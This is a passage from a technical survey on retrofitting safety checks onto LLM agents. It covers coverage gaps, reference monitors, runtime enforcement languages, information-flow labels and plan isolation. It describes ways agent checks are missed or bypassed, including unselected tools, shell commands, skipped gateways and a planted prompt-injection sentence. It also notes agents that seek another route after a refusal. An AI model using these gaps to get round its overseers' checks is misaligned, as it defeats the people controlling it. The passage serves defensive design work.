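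In *Harmless Advice*, Dantas and Walker define harmless advice as advice that may stop a program or otherwise change whether it finishes, and may use input and output, such as writing a log, but does not otherwise influence the program's final result. They designed a programming language that enforces this by giving each piece of code a protection level, with advice below the main program. Advice can read the main program's data but cannot pass any information back. They proved that if a program finishes with result v₁ when low-level code is present and with v₂ when that code is replaced by an empty value, then v₁ = v₂.

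Dantas and Walker also rewrote the security policies from an earlier thesis in their language, and all but one were harmless. This is good evidence that many security policies can be separated from a program's work. But the theorem applies only to runs that finish, so it doesn't guarantee anything about what a program leaves behind when a policy stops it.

A policy's author does not have to prove which category each policy belongs to if the language it is written in guarantees the category. Djoko Djoko, Douence and Fradet (2009), in *Aspects Preserving Properties*, used categories inspired by Katz's and proposed special languages in which every aspect belongs to a known category. If a policy language for agents allowed only two outcomes, "allow" and "end the run", its rules could never change the arguments of a call.

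### Checks on the office agent

These researchers studied ordinary programs, but their definitions can be applied to the office agent.

Logging fits the most restrictive classes. `ToolLog` is a spectator, and it is both spectative and harmless. But Katz pointed out that a spectative aspect can expose a hidden value by copying it somewhere visible. A log with the full text of every email is a second copy of the customer data, which the company also has to protect. Developers also have to store the log where the agent can't access it. If it is on the drive that `read_file` opens, the model may take it as input and act differently.

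Spending limits also begin by changing nothing, since they only count calls or money. If the harness ends the run when the limit is reached, the check is regulative. It is also harmless in the sense used by Dantas and Walker, who listed resource accounting among the uses of harmless advice. Ending the run adds no new behaviour, but the accounts team may never receive the agent's summary. If the harness instead switches to a cheaper model and continues, the limit can change the agent's results, so it is neither regulative nor harmless.

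The usual way of refusing a tool call is not regulative either. `CustomerDataRule` skips the call to `send_email`, returns a message and lets the agent continue, which Katz's definition of regulative aspects excludes. The rule also isn't harmless, because the message influences what the model does next. In Clifton's terms it is an assistant, since it does not always call `proceed`, and somebody should accept it by name. Agent frameworks already come close to meeting this requirement. A developer who passes a list of middleware to a LangChain agent names the checks that may change the agent's behaviour, and a settings file for hooks works much like Clifton's package-wide file.

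A refusal can be weakly invasive if it resembles a failure the harness could already handle. Suppose `send_email` sometimes returned an error because the mail server was down. The harness could then already reach a state where the email had not been sent and the prompt contained an error message. A refusal in the same format returns it to that kind of state. If `send_email` had always succeeded, the refusal would create a new kind of state, and nobody would have tested how the code that follows handles it.

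However, Katz's guarantee for this class is less useful for an agent than for an ordinary program. Under the guarantee, any condition that was true in every state of the unprotected agent stays true after the check is added. Few useful conditions are true in every state, because a model can request almost any sequence of tool calls.

Operator approval can belong to several classes, depending on how the operator responds. While the operator is deciding, the check only delays a step, so it is regulative. The agent then continues as it would have done if the operator approves, and otherwise the result is the same as any other refusal. Some harnesses also let the operator edit the command before it runs, which makes the check invasive because it changes the agent's data.

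Even a delay can spoil a task. If an agent waits an hour for approval to send a summary of the March sales report, and someone corrects the report during that hour, the agent will send a summary of the old version. Katz's results do not cover this case, because they exclude elapsed time and the report is outside the program. Whoever writes the approval check would have to know which tasks depend on fresh information.

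### A refusal halfway through a task

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to hand a customer survey over to an outside consultant. The model chooses four steps:

1. It uses `run_shell` to move the customer list from the sales folder to an archive.
2. It uses `post_to_web` to publish a notice that a consultant will phone customers on Monday.
3. It uses `send_email` to send the list to the consultant.
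4. It uses `send_email` to tell the sales team that the handover is complete.

`CustomerDataRule` blocks the third step. No customer data has left the company, so `G(not leaked)` is still true. But blocking the step breaks a liveness property the employee also expected to hold, `G(notice ⇒ F delivered)`, which says that once the notice is published, the consultant eventually receives the list.

| Step | What remains after the refusal | What it would take to undo |
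|---|---|---|
| Move the list | The sales team can't find its file | Move it back, if nobody has saved a new file in its place |
| Publish the notice | Customers expect a phone call | A way to delete the post, and a correction for people who read it |
| Email the consultant | Nothing, because the email never left | Nothing |
| Email the sales team | A false report, if the model sends it anyway | A second email |

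Ending the run at the third step would prevent the false report but leave the first two problems in place. A check that does this can still be harmless in Dantas and Walker's sense, because their definition concerns the program's final result, while most of an agent's effects are on files, websites and people.

Refusing earlier would avoid this. Katz identified a special class of regulative aspects that restrict only requests from outside the program, not its internal steps. These preserve liveness as well as safety properties, because a rejected request never starts and so cannot stop halfway. For the office agent, such a check would run before the first tool call and could reject a request that openly asks to send customer data to an outsider. But the employee may have written only "hand the survey over to the consultant", and the harness cannot detect that this involves the customer list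 until the model has chosen its steps.

Developers could instead instruct the model to start with the step most likely to be refused. That would work well in this example, since the agent would try to email the consultant first and find out about the rule before it had moved or published anything. However, this would change how the agent does its ordinary work, which the check was supposed to leave alone.

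### Why undo needs the tools' help

Katz classed rollback as weakly invasive because the aspect records the program's values and later restores them, so the program resumes from a state it has already been in. A harness can do this with the data it controls, for instance by removing the last few messages from the prompt and letting the model choose again. But restoring the prompt does not change the website or the consultant's inbox, which are outside the harness. It may even make matters worse, because the model would have no record of having published the notice.

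To reverse outside effects, the harness needs an opposite action for each tool. Kienzle and Guerraoui's OPTIMA could use such actions, but they stressed that the application's programmer has to supply the knowledge of what a function does, because it cannot be guessed automatically. The programmer of `post_to_web` would have to return an identifier for each post and write another function that deletes it. An email to an outside address has no dependable opposite, because the agent can send a correction but the recipient will still have the original.

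`run_shell` is harder still, because a shell command can do almost anything. The harness could copy the company's folders before each command and restore the copy after a failure, much as `Recoverable` does with objects. This needs no help from the tool's author and works well in a folder that only the agent uses. On a shared drive, a colleague may edit a document after the harness makes the copy, and restoring the copy would erase that edit. To prevent this, the drive itself has to lock files or track versions. Restoring the folders also can't undo a command that sent data over the network.

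Another option is to hold back irreversible actions until the end of the task, as Kienzle and Guerraoui described. The harness would put emails and web posts in an outbox and release them only if every step succeeded. In the consultant example, customers would never have seen the notice. But if the agent has to email the accounts team a question and wait for the answer, the outbox will hold the question until the task ends, and the task cannot end without the answer. This is the same deadlock as in the example of the two bank accounts. Someone who understands the task has to mark that email for immediate release.

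An outbox also changes what a tool's result means. When `send_email` returns, the message is only waiting in the outbox, and the model needs to be told so. The mail server may still reject the address after the agent has finished, when no task is running to handle the error.

Kienzle and Guerraoui wanted one person to write both the application and its transactions, because only that person would know enough to make them fit. The office agent has no such person, since the company's security staff write the rule, other developers supply the tools, and the model chooses the steps while the task is running. A harness can prompt the model to repair the damage, because the model at least has a record of the task. The model might move the customer list back and publish a correction. The security staff then don't have to foresee every half-finished task, but they have no guarantee that the repair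 will be right. Each repair is also a new action with its own risks, so it has to pass the company's checks.

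## Reaching every action that matters

A repair passes through the company's checks only if one of them covers the tool the repair uses. `CustomerDataRule` covers only `send_email`, so it does not yet meet the coverage condition. In the 1970s, when organisations wanted many people to share one computer, security researchers worked out what is needed to meet that condition.

### The reference monitor

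Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of a panel that advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share a machine. The panel was most concerned about malicious users, meaning people who are entitled to use the computer and write programs to get at data they are not cleared for. It recommended basing secure systems on a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user is authorised to do. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

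- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs. If some programs are exempt, they count as part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read a file or print, and most of the operating system ran with that limit switched off. The hardware check therefore did not always run. GCOS III as a whole did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

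Anderson wrote that unless designers build security into a system from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". The report made a limited exception for existing machines whose users could only query a database and could not write their own programs. The Air Force could add a monitor to such a machine because every request for data would go through the query software, which could contain the check. It would still have to trust everyone who had worked on the underlying operating system.

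The office agent has both kinds of tool. `read_file`, `send_email` and `post_to_web` each do one thing, like the query software. `run_shell` runs whatever the model writes, which makes the agent a general programming system, and the panel considered the systems of its time inadequate for that case. Operating systems have since become much better at confining programs, but someone still has to decide what to confine.

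Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed a similar requirement, called complete mediation, among eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The requirement applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. It is also a reason to distrust reusing the result of an earlier check. Suppose an operator approves all of the office agent's emails for the rest of the day, and at noon the company withdraws the employee's right to contact clients. The harness then has to discard the stored approval, or it will keep sending emails that are no longer authorised.

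Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is to list what is permitted and refuse everything else. If a legitimate action is left off the list, someone soon complains that it doesn't work. An omission from a list of forbidden actions is harder to notice, because the system allows the action and normal use may not reveal the mistake.

Both works assumed an intruder, but most agents are not trying to steal anything. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that even a system with no real protection may prevent enough mistakes that any breach is probably deliberate. A company might reasonably want only this protection against mistakes from a check on its own agent. But an incomplete check is less adequate for an agent than for an ordinary program that makes occasional errors, because an agent is exposed to prompt injection and can try another route after a refusal.

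### Selecting actions by name and by effect

The pointcut in `CustomerDataRule` selects a function by its name, but the company's rule is about an effect, customer data leaving the company. Two actions are effect-equivalent when they have the same external effects. Emailing the customer list to a consultant and publishing it on the website are equivalent under the rule because both send customer data outside the company, even though they reach different people.

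| Tool | Can it send customer data out? | Does the pointcut select it? |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | no | no |
| `send_email` | yes | yes |
| `post_to_web` | yes | no |
| `run_shell` | yes | no |

So three tools can send data out, and the pointcut selects only one of them. The model call may be a fourth route, depending on where the company draws its boundary. `read_file` adds a document's text to the prompt, and if another company hosts the model, the harness sends the prompt to that company. Most companies that use such a model have presumably accepted this by contract, but if a company hasn't, the model call counts as a route too.

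In general, let B be the set of actions that would break a rule and N the set that its pointcut selects. Coverage requires every action in B to be in N (B ⊆ N). N can safely be larger than B, because the advice can let harmless actions proceed. `CustomerDataRule` could therefore select all four tools with `OfficeTools.*` and use its advice to block only the calls that would break the rule.

This solves the problem for `post_to_web`, whose only effect is to publish the text in its arguments, but not for `run_shell`. The pointcut now selects every shell command, but the advice still has to determine what each command would do, and no program can predict the effects of every possible program. The advice can refuse all shell commands, permit a short list of well-understood ones, or estimate a command's effects from its text. Permitting a short list is the fail-safe choice, but it removes much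 of the reason for giving an agent a shell.

### Access control as an aspect

Researchers began to use aspects for security soon after AspectJ appeared. In *Separation of Concerns for Security*, Viega and Evans argued that most developers know little about writing secure code, and proposed that developers write the application while a security expert specifies the policy separately. In *Security Through Aspect-oriented Programming*, De Win, Vanhaute and De Decker (2002) used access control to test how well aspects could separate security from an application. Access control is a good test because a check must run before every protected operation, wherever that operation is in the program.

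*Developing Secure Applications Through Aspect-Oriented Programming* describes case studies in which De Win, Joosen and Piessens secured applications with AspectJ. They found the results encouraging and the technique effective, but identified problems for aspect language developers to solve. Moving a policy into an aspect also doesn't guarantee that the list of places to check is complete.

Completing the list may require changes to the base program. For example, a company might want to add access control to a file server. The obvious pointcut selects the call that opens a file. But if the server keeps popular files in an array in memory and answers some requests from there, those requests never open a file, so the check doesn't run. AspectJ has no join point for reading a single item from an array. The server's developers could move the lookup into its own function, which the pointcut could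 then select. This is a small change, but whoever makes it has to know that the array exists. Kiczales and colleagues similarly had to rewrite their image filters' loops so that the weaver could recognise them.

*One step closer to modularizing security code* (2013), a blog post, calls using AspectJ for all security code a step in the right direction but not a complete solution, because "Someone still needs to say where checks need to go!" In its example, programmers had added new code to Java's standard library without the appropriate security checks. An aspect would have prevented this only if its pointcut already included the new code. Even a pattern as broad as `OfficeTools.*` misses a new tool that a developer puts in a different class.

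Aspects can also violate the requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. In *A Permission System for Secure AOP*, De Borger, De Win and colleagues pointed out that an aspect typically has broad, sometimes unrestricted, rights to read and change the base program's data. An aspect from an outside supplier could therefore interfere with the program or with the data that a security check relies on. They built a prototype that restricts what aspects may do while the program runs. For agents, the equivalent risk is a plug-in that runs in the same process as the checks. It is safer to run the checks in a separate process that neither the plug-in nor the agent can modify.

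### AgentSpec, an aspect language for agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small language for writing safety rules for agents. They presented it as runtime enforcement, the practice of monitoring a program as it runs and intervening when it breaks a rule, but its parts correspond closely to those of an aspect. Their introductory example involves an agent that can transfer money. A user often sends money to a son named Bob, and the rule is meant to catch a transfer to some other Bob:

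```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
  !is_to_family_member
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

| Part of the rule | Equivalent in AspectJ | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| `trigger` | pointcut | the moment before a transfer |
| `check` | a condition on the pointcut or in the advice | the recipient is not a family member |
| `enforce` | advice | ask the user to confirm |

A trigger can be a planned action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. The `check` part contains predicates, which are functions that return true or false. They describe the unsafe case, so a rule takes effect only if all its predicates are true. The rule can then do one or more of four things:

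- `stop` ends the task.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to go ahead.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the rule's author chose in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule its plan would break and has it choose a corrected action.

For agents built on LangChain, AgentSpec intercepts the function that runs each turn of the agent's loop, without changing the agent's own logic. Its rules can run before an action, after the action returns a result, and when the agent finishes. The developer supplies the predicates, for example a Python function that looks for file-deleting commands in the code the agent is about to run.

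#### What the tests covered

Wang and colleagues tested the language on an agent that writes and runs Python code, an agent that controls a robot in household tasks, and a self-driving system. They wrote the first set of rules by hand from descriptions of the risks (the driving rules came from earlier work), then had OpenAI's o1 model write another set.

| Agent | Risky test cases | Result with hand-written rules | Cases stopped with o1's rules |
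|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | over 90% of unsafe code detected | 87.26% |
| Household robot | 250 | no hazardous task completed | 95.56% |
| Self-driving system | 8 | all runs obeyed the law | 5 of 8 |

The code agent refused many of the risky instructions and tried to run a program in 422 cases. In two categories of risk, 58 of these programs did not contain the fault the instruction asked for, and no rule flagged them. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or about 91%. Most of the 31 they did not flag were in a single category, code with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly, such as through how long an operation takes. Reviewers then judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

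The robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without AgentSpec and none with it. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. The rules also ran quickly. Reading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds. Evaluating the predicates took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for code, where a whole task took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, where a whole task took 9.82 seconds. Asking a user or a second model takes much longer.

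These are good results for rules aimed at known dangers, but they are weaker evidence of coverage, because the hand-written rules were based on descriptions of the same risks that the tests posed. Anderson made a similar point about "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it. If such a team fails, the system may be secure, or the team may have overlooked something.

The rules that o1 wrote could fail in unfamiliar cases. A rule protecting configuration files sometimes covered only the files and folders mentioned in its examples and missed similar ones. Another rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Newer models would probably write better rules, but they would still need to identify which actions matter.

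#### How the rules select actions

The hand-written rule against pouring damage works better because it uses fail-safe defaults. When the robot is about to pour something, the rule stops the task unless the target is on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants, so its author did not have to think of laptops. This one rule prevented 96 of the risky cases. However, its trigger still selects an action by name. In a real kitchen, dropping a full mug onto a laptop would also wet it, but AgentSpec treats dropping and pouring as separate events, so dropping needs its own rule.

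The code agent has a single action for running Python, so a rule that selects that action by name covers every program the agent writes. The predicates are the weak point here. For example, one rule prompts the user to inspect any program that both requests a page from a website outside a permitted list and writes output. The rule checks the program's text for both features but doesn't trace whether the output comes from that page. Wang and colleagues considered this a sufficient first safeguard and noted that data-flow analysis, which traces how values move through a program, could make it more accurate.

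Their rule against collisions is closer to selecting by effect. Whenever the car's surroundings change, the rule checks whether the vehicle in front is less than 10 metres away, regardless of which driving decision brought the two together. If it is, the rule adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. This works because the car's sensors can measure the danger before any harm occurs. A data leak gives no similar warning, because the rule has already failed by the time customer data is outside the company.

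### Three places for a check

A company can run a safety check when the model makes a tool call, inside the tool's code, or at the operating system or network level. The location affects which actions the check covers and how much information about their meaning is still available when it runs.

| Place | What the check reaches | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | every tool that the harness runs | what happens inside a tool after it starts |
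| Tool's own code | every use of that tool, including by other software | other tools, and usually the user's request |
| Operating system or network | every file or connection that the confined programs use | the purpose of the action, and often the contents |

When the agent calls a tool, the harness has the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation so far. A rule can use these to compare an email with what the employee asked for. For `run_shell`, though, the argument is only the text of a command, and that command may start other programs that never go through the harness.

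A check inside `send_email` also applies to any other software that calls the function, such as a program that sends invoices every night. The check can also use details that the tool call lacks. For example, the model may have written "accounts" as the recipient, and only the tool's code turns that into a list of addresses, one of which might belong to an outside bookkeeper. But the function normally receives no record of the employee's request, and the check has no effect on `post_to_web`.

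The operating system can restrict every program that a shell command starts, because those programs need it to open files and make network connections. Linux Security Modules, for example, can run such checks at fixed places inside Linux. The extreme case is the descriptor register that Saltzer and Schroeder described, a piece of hardware between the processor and the memory. It holds the start and length of the area a program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against them. The program cannot avoid this check, but the hardware has no information about what is stored at an address or why the program is accessing it.

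A network check has more information, including at least the destination, so it could stop all traffic to unknown sites. But if the office agent is allowed to use the company's mail server, an email containing the March summary may be indistinguishable at the network level from one containing the customer list, particularly if the connection is encrypted. And if a tool runs on a supplier's computers, the company's network check covers the request to the supplier but not what the supplier's software does next.

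The company can partly offset these weaknesses by combining restrictions in the operating system with rules at the tool call. Suppose it uses the operating system to remove all network access from `run_shell`, and blocks any other way for shell commands to pass data out. This doesn't require interpreting individual commands. Only `send_email` and `post_to_web` can then send data out, and a rule at the tool call can select both by name and examine what they send.

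### One gateway for every effect

Taken further, this idea is the best argument that developers can add checks later. If everything an agent does to the outside world passes through one narrow gateway, the company can attach its rule there and cover every tool that can send data out, including tools that nobody has written yet.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a gateway of this kind for agents that manage cloud computing systems. The model can't issue commands directly. Instead, it submits an intent, which states an action, a target, any parameters and a justification. Software called the control plane then compares the action with the company's policies and the actual state of the system, and compares the justification with current measurements. If a model justifies shutting down a machine by stating that its processor is overloaded, but the processor is only 15% busy,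 the control plane rejects the intent. It also rejects an intent if an error occurs during a check. The control plane carries out approved intents itself, using credentials that expire after the action.

A test of a prototype used 10,000 simulated intents, of which 2,500 were unsafe or inconsistent with the facts. The policy check stopped 2,325 of these and the consistency check the other 175. The control plane carried out all 7,500 legitimate intents. It added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds, and 95% of delays were under about 22 milliseconds.

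The design's guarantees depend on the assumption that every change to the system goes through the control plane, which He and Yu call closed execution. They enforce this by keeping all credentials that can change anything inside the control plane, so a program elsewhere can't change anything. They state that the guarantees don't extend to systems with other routes. Their benchmark could not test the assumption, because all 10,000 intents arrived at the gateway. A score of 100% means that the gateway judged those intents correctly, but the score would have been the same if the agent had also had a route that skipped the gateway.

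The assumption also concerns changes, but a leak can happen without changing anything in the company's own systems. To enforce the customer-data rule, the gateway would have to control every outgoing connection as well as the credentials. Different concerns may need different gateways, or one gateway broad enough for all of them. A broader gateway contains more code, which makes Anderson's third requirement harder to meet.

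A company that already has such a gateway can add rules to it with little effort. Creating one for an existing agent means changing the architecture, which affects every tool. In the office agent, `send_email` may hold the password for the mail server, `post_to_web` may hold a key for the website, and `run_shell` may have all the rights of the employee's account. The developers would have to move the password and the key into the gateway, change both tools to send their requests there, and run shell commands under an account with far fewer rights. They would have to do the same for every tool they added later.

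Some tasks would stop working, such as using `run_shell` to download public statistics or update software. If employees relied on these functions, the developers would have to provide them through the gateway and decide, for each one, which destinations to permit and what the agent may send there. An agent that needed few such connections would be easy to convert, but if users valued an agent mainly because its shell can do anything, the gateway would remove part of what they valued.

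## What a check can know where it runs

Even if the company sends every outgoing message through such a gateway, the check still has to determine whether a message contains customer data, and `CustomerData.appearsIn` can examine only its text. Comparing the text with the customer database would catch a list that the model copied word for word. It would probably miss a sentence that the model might write after reading the same list, such as "our largest client in Leeds is three months behind on its payments".

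A cleverer comparison would help, but it cannot solve the whole problem, because identical emails can have different origins. Imagine two runs that both end with this call:

```
send_email("consultant", "Please ring Dana Okafor on 0113 496 0182")
```

In one run, the agent took the name and number from the customer list, and in the other it took them from a press release the company had already published. The rule forbids the first email and allows the second, but a check that receives only the arguments of the call has to return the same result for both. `read_file` had opened a different document in each run, but nothing in the office agent passed that information to the check.

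Rules vary in how much information they need:

| Rule for the office agent | What the check needs |
|---|---|
| Never email anyone outside the company | the recipient in the current call |
| Get a manager's approval before emailing an outsider | the earlier events in the run |
| Never send customer data to an outsider | the origin of the text in the message |

A rule about the current call is the easiest to add later, because harnesses already pass the tool's name and arguments to a hook. The other two kinds of rule require someone to keep a record.

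### What a monitor can enforce from one run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has the history of the run so far. It has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider showed that any rule it enforces must therefore meet three conditions, where σ is a run, τ is a partial run and p is the test that the monitor applies:

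1. `P(Π) = ∀σ ∈ Π: p(σ)`. The rule P accepts a set of possible runs Π if each run passes the test by itself.
2. `¬p(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬p(τσ)`. If a partial run fails, every continuation of it fails too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation stand in the hope that later steps will repair it.
3. `¬p(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬p(σ[..i])`. Any run that fails has already failed after some finite number of steps i.

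Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties in the logical sense that Katz used. A promise that the consultant will eventually receive the customer survey is not a safety property, because the survey could always still arrive later. A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a file, because time keeps passing after it halts the program.

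Schneider's main example is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In the second state, it halts the program at any attempt to send. This monitor would stop the office agent from emailing the customer list. It would also stop the agent from sending the summary of the March sales report, because the agent must read a file to write it.

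Agent harnesses usually refuse a call and let the model continue, whereas Schneider's monitors halt the program. Schneider considered monitors that could do either and concluded that they enforce the same set of rules as monitors that only halt. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) analysed monitors that can also suppress a single action, insert actions of their own, or do both. They required that the monitor's output always obey the rule, and that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already obeyed it.

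How much the extra powers help depends on what "keep its meaning" requires. If a monitor must pass each permitted action through unchanged before handling the next, it can still enforce only safety properties, at least for programs that can attempt any sequence of actions. If it may produce a different but equivalent sequence, it can enforce more. Ligatti and colleagues gave the example of a cable car whose passengers may show their tickets before or after boarding. When a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, halting would be premature because the passenger may be about to show it, but doing nothing would be risky. The monitor can insert a ticket-showing action before the boarding, which does no harm if the passenger then shows the ticket again.

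The outbox that holds an agent's emails until the end of a task uses both powers, because it suppresses each email and inserts it later. It preserves the meaning of a run only if the delay makes no difference. Ligatti and colleagues noted that the stricter standard usually suits interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue. A model normally needs the result of one tool call before it chooses the next, so editing gives a check on an agent less extra power than it might seem.

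### Rules about the order of calls

Schneider's limit leaves room for many useful rules. Basin et al. (2012) list access rules based on history among those a monitor can enforce, and Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for rules of this kind. In one of their tests, the agent works for an online shop and must identify a customer before it looks up an order. In a simplified notation, the rule is:

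```
before   get_order_details(order)
require  an earlier call: user = find_user_id_by_email(email)
where    the call found a user
and      state(order_belongs_to(order)) is that user
```

An earlier call must have found the customer, and that customer must own the order. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run, translates the record and the rules into a logical formula, and has a solver test whether the formula can be true. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. Agent-C can back up within a half-written response if the model's weights are available, but with a commercial model it has to send the prompt again.

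Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges an agent's output against a written policy. These are the results for ordinary requests to the shop:

| Model | Guard | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
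| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |

The perfect scores were almost guaranteed, because Agent-C enforced the same rules that the test measured. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, although part of it comes from the scoring, which gave no credit for tasks the agent finished by breaking a rule. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on airline bookings with Qwen3-32B (38.7% against 35.8%). When simulated shop customers tried to get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do something harmful, it did so in 29.4% of cases without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

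The rule needs `state` because the history of earlier calls may not show who owns an order. The function `order_belongs_to` looks this up in the shop's own records. The rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card needs a similar function. The tools' developers have to write these functions. This takes little work, but whoever writes a check cannot do it without access to the tools' data.

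Agent-C can also express rules about the future, such as a requirement to close every file the agent opens. The limit that Schneider described applies to these rules. If the model tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C can end the run with an error, but it cannot guarantee that the model will ever close the file.

Some facts do not exist yet when a check runs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot told to visit three rooms. Software can check the plan against the rest hours before the robot moves. But it needs current information about the building to find out that one room is closed for a medical procedure, and it can check speed and distance only while the robot is moving. The paper concludes that no single check can establish that the robot is safe. The office agent has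 the same problem on a smaller scale, because a check that runs before the first tool call cannot account for files the agent has not opened yet.

### Why one run cannot reveal a leak

The customer-data rule is about information flow, meaning whether someone outside can learn something about the customers from what the agent sends. A complete record of the run would still not settle this. Suppose the agent reads the customer list and then emails an outsider the time of a meeting. There are four conceivable runs:

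| Run | Is Acme on the customer list? | Time in the email |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 pm |
| B | yes | 4 pm |
| C | no | 3 pm |
| D | no | 4 pm |

If all four are equally likely, the recipient learns nothing about Acme from the time. But if the agent works so that only A and D can happen, a recipient who reads "3 pm" learns that Acme is a customer. Run A has the same file, call and text in both cases. Whether it leaks depends on what the agent would have sent if the list had been different, and a monitor following run A has no record of that.

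Schneider used an argument of this form to show that no monitor that sees only one run can exactly enforce the rule against information flow. A monitor could even cause the leak by halting runs B and C. Ligatti and colleagues' editing monitors have the same limitation, since they also work from a single run. Writing the rule as `G(not leaked)` obscures this problem, because the formula works only if each run on its own determines whether `leaked` is true.

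In practice, designers enforce a stricter rule that they can check from a single run. One such rule, Schneider's ban on sending after reading, stops nearly all useful work. Designers can instead label each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and assume that anything the model has read may have influenced what it writes. This milder rule still blocks some harmless messages, but far fewer.

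### Labels that travel with the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. Each value carries two labels. The confidentiality label is the set of people allowed to read the value. If the model combines a document for sales and accounts with one for sales and legal, only sales may read the result:

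```
{sales, accounts} ∩ {sales, legal} = {sales}
```

The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a result is untrusted if any of its inputs was. The label is included because unsafe behaviour can come from what influenced an action as well as from the action's content, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out. For example, an email with harmless text is still a problem if a planted instruction determined who receives it.

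Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy. One policy allows a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read everything that went into it. The second policy distinguishes the two emails about Dana Okafor, because the customer list would be labeled {sales} and the press release's label would include everyone.

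Somebody has to supply the first labels. Costa and colleagues wrote wrappers around the tools to do this, and treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. For the office agent, the sharing permissions on the company's drive could supply most of the labels if employees have set those permissions correctly.

Attaching labels and policies to an ordinary agent works badly, however. The agent puts every tool result into one prompt, so the whole conversation takes on the most restrictive labels of anything in it. After the model reads one untrusted email, every later decision counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks, using the model GPT-4o. The percentages are tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

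| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The added checks stopped every attack, but the ordinary agent then failed most of its banking and Slack tasks. FIDES also changed how the agent plans, which restored some of the lost performance, except on travel tasks.

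### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), makes that change more completely. The model that chooses the actions never receives the data they work on. For the March sales report, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and no documents. It writes the plan as a short program, in what *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes as a restricted subset of Python.
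2. Other software runs the program. It stores the text of the report in a variable, and the planning model does not receive the contents.
3. When a step requires understanding the text, the software passes the variable to a second model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the origin of the data in the arguments with the company's policy, and refuses the call if the policy forbids it.

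The program might look like this:

```
report  = read_file("march_sales")
summary = ask_isolated_model("Summarise this report", report)
send_email("accounts", summary)
```

Suppose an attacker has hidden the sentence "send this file to the following address" in the report. The isolated model may follow that instruction and produce a strange summary, but it cannot call a tool. The program specified the recipient and the order of the steps before any software opened the report. An attacker can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the isolated model return an empty one. Costa and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of the same technique in FIDES.

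The restriction also rules out some legitimate work. If an employee asks the agent to carry out the tasks on a to-do list, a planner that never receives the list cannot plan them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES provably prevent planted instructions from triggering consequential actions, if the labels and policies are right. They also report that these designs complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that Python features such as exceptions make the plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

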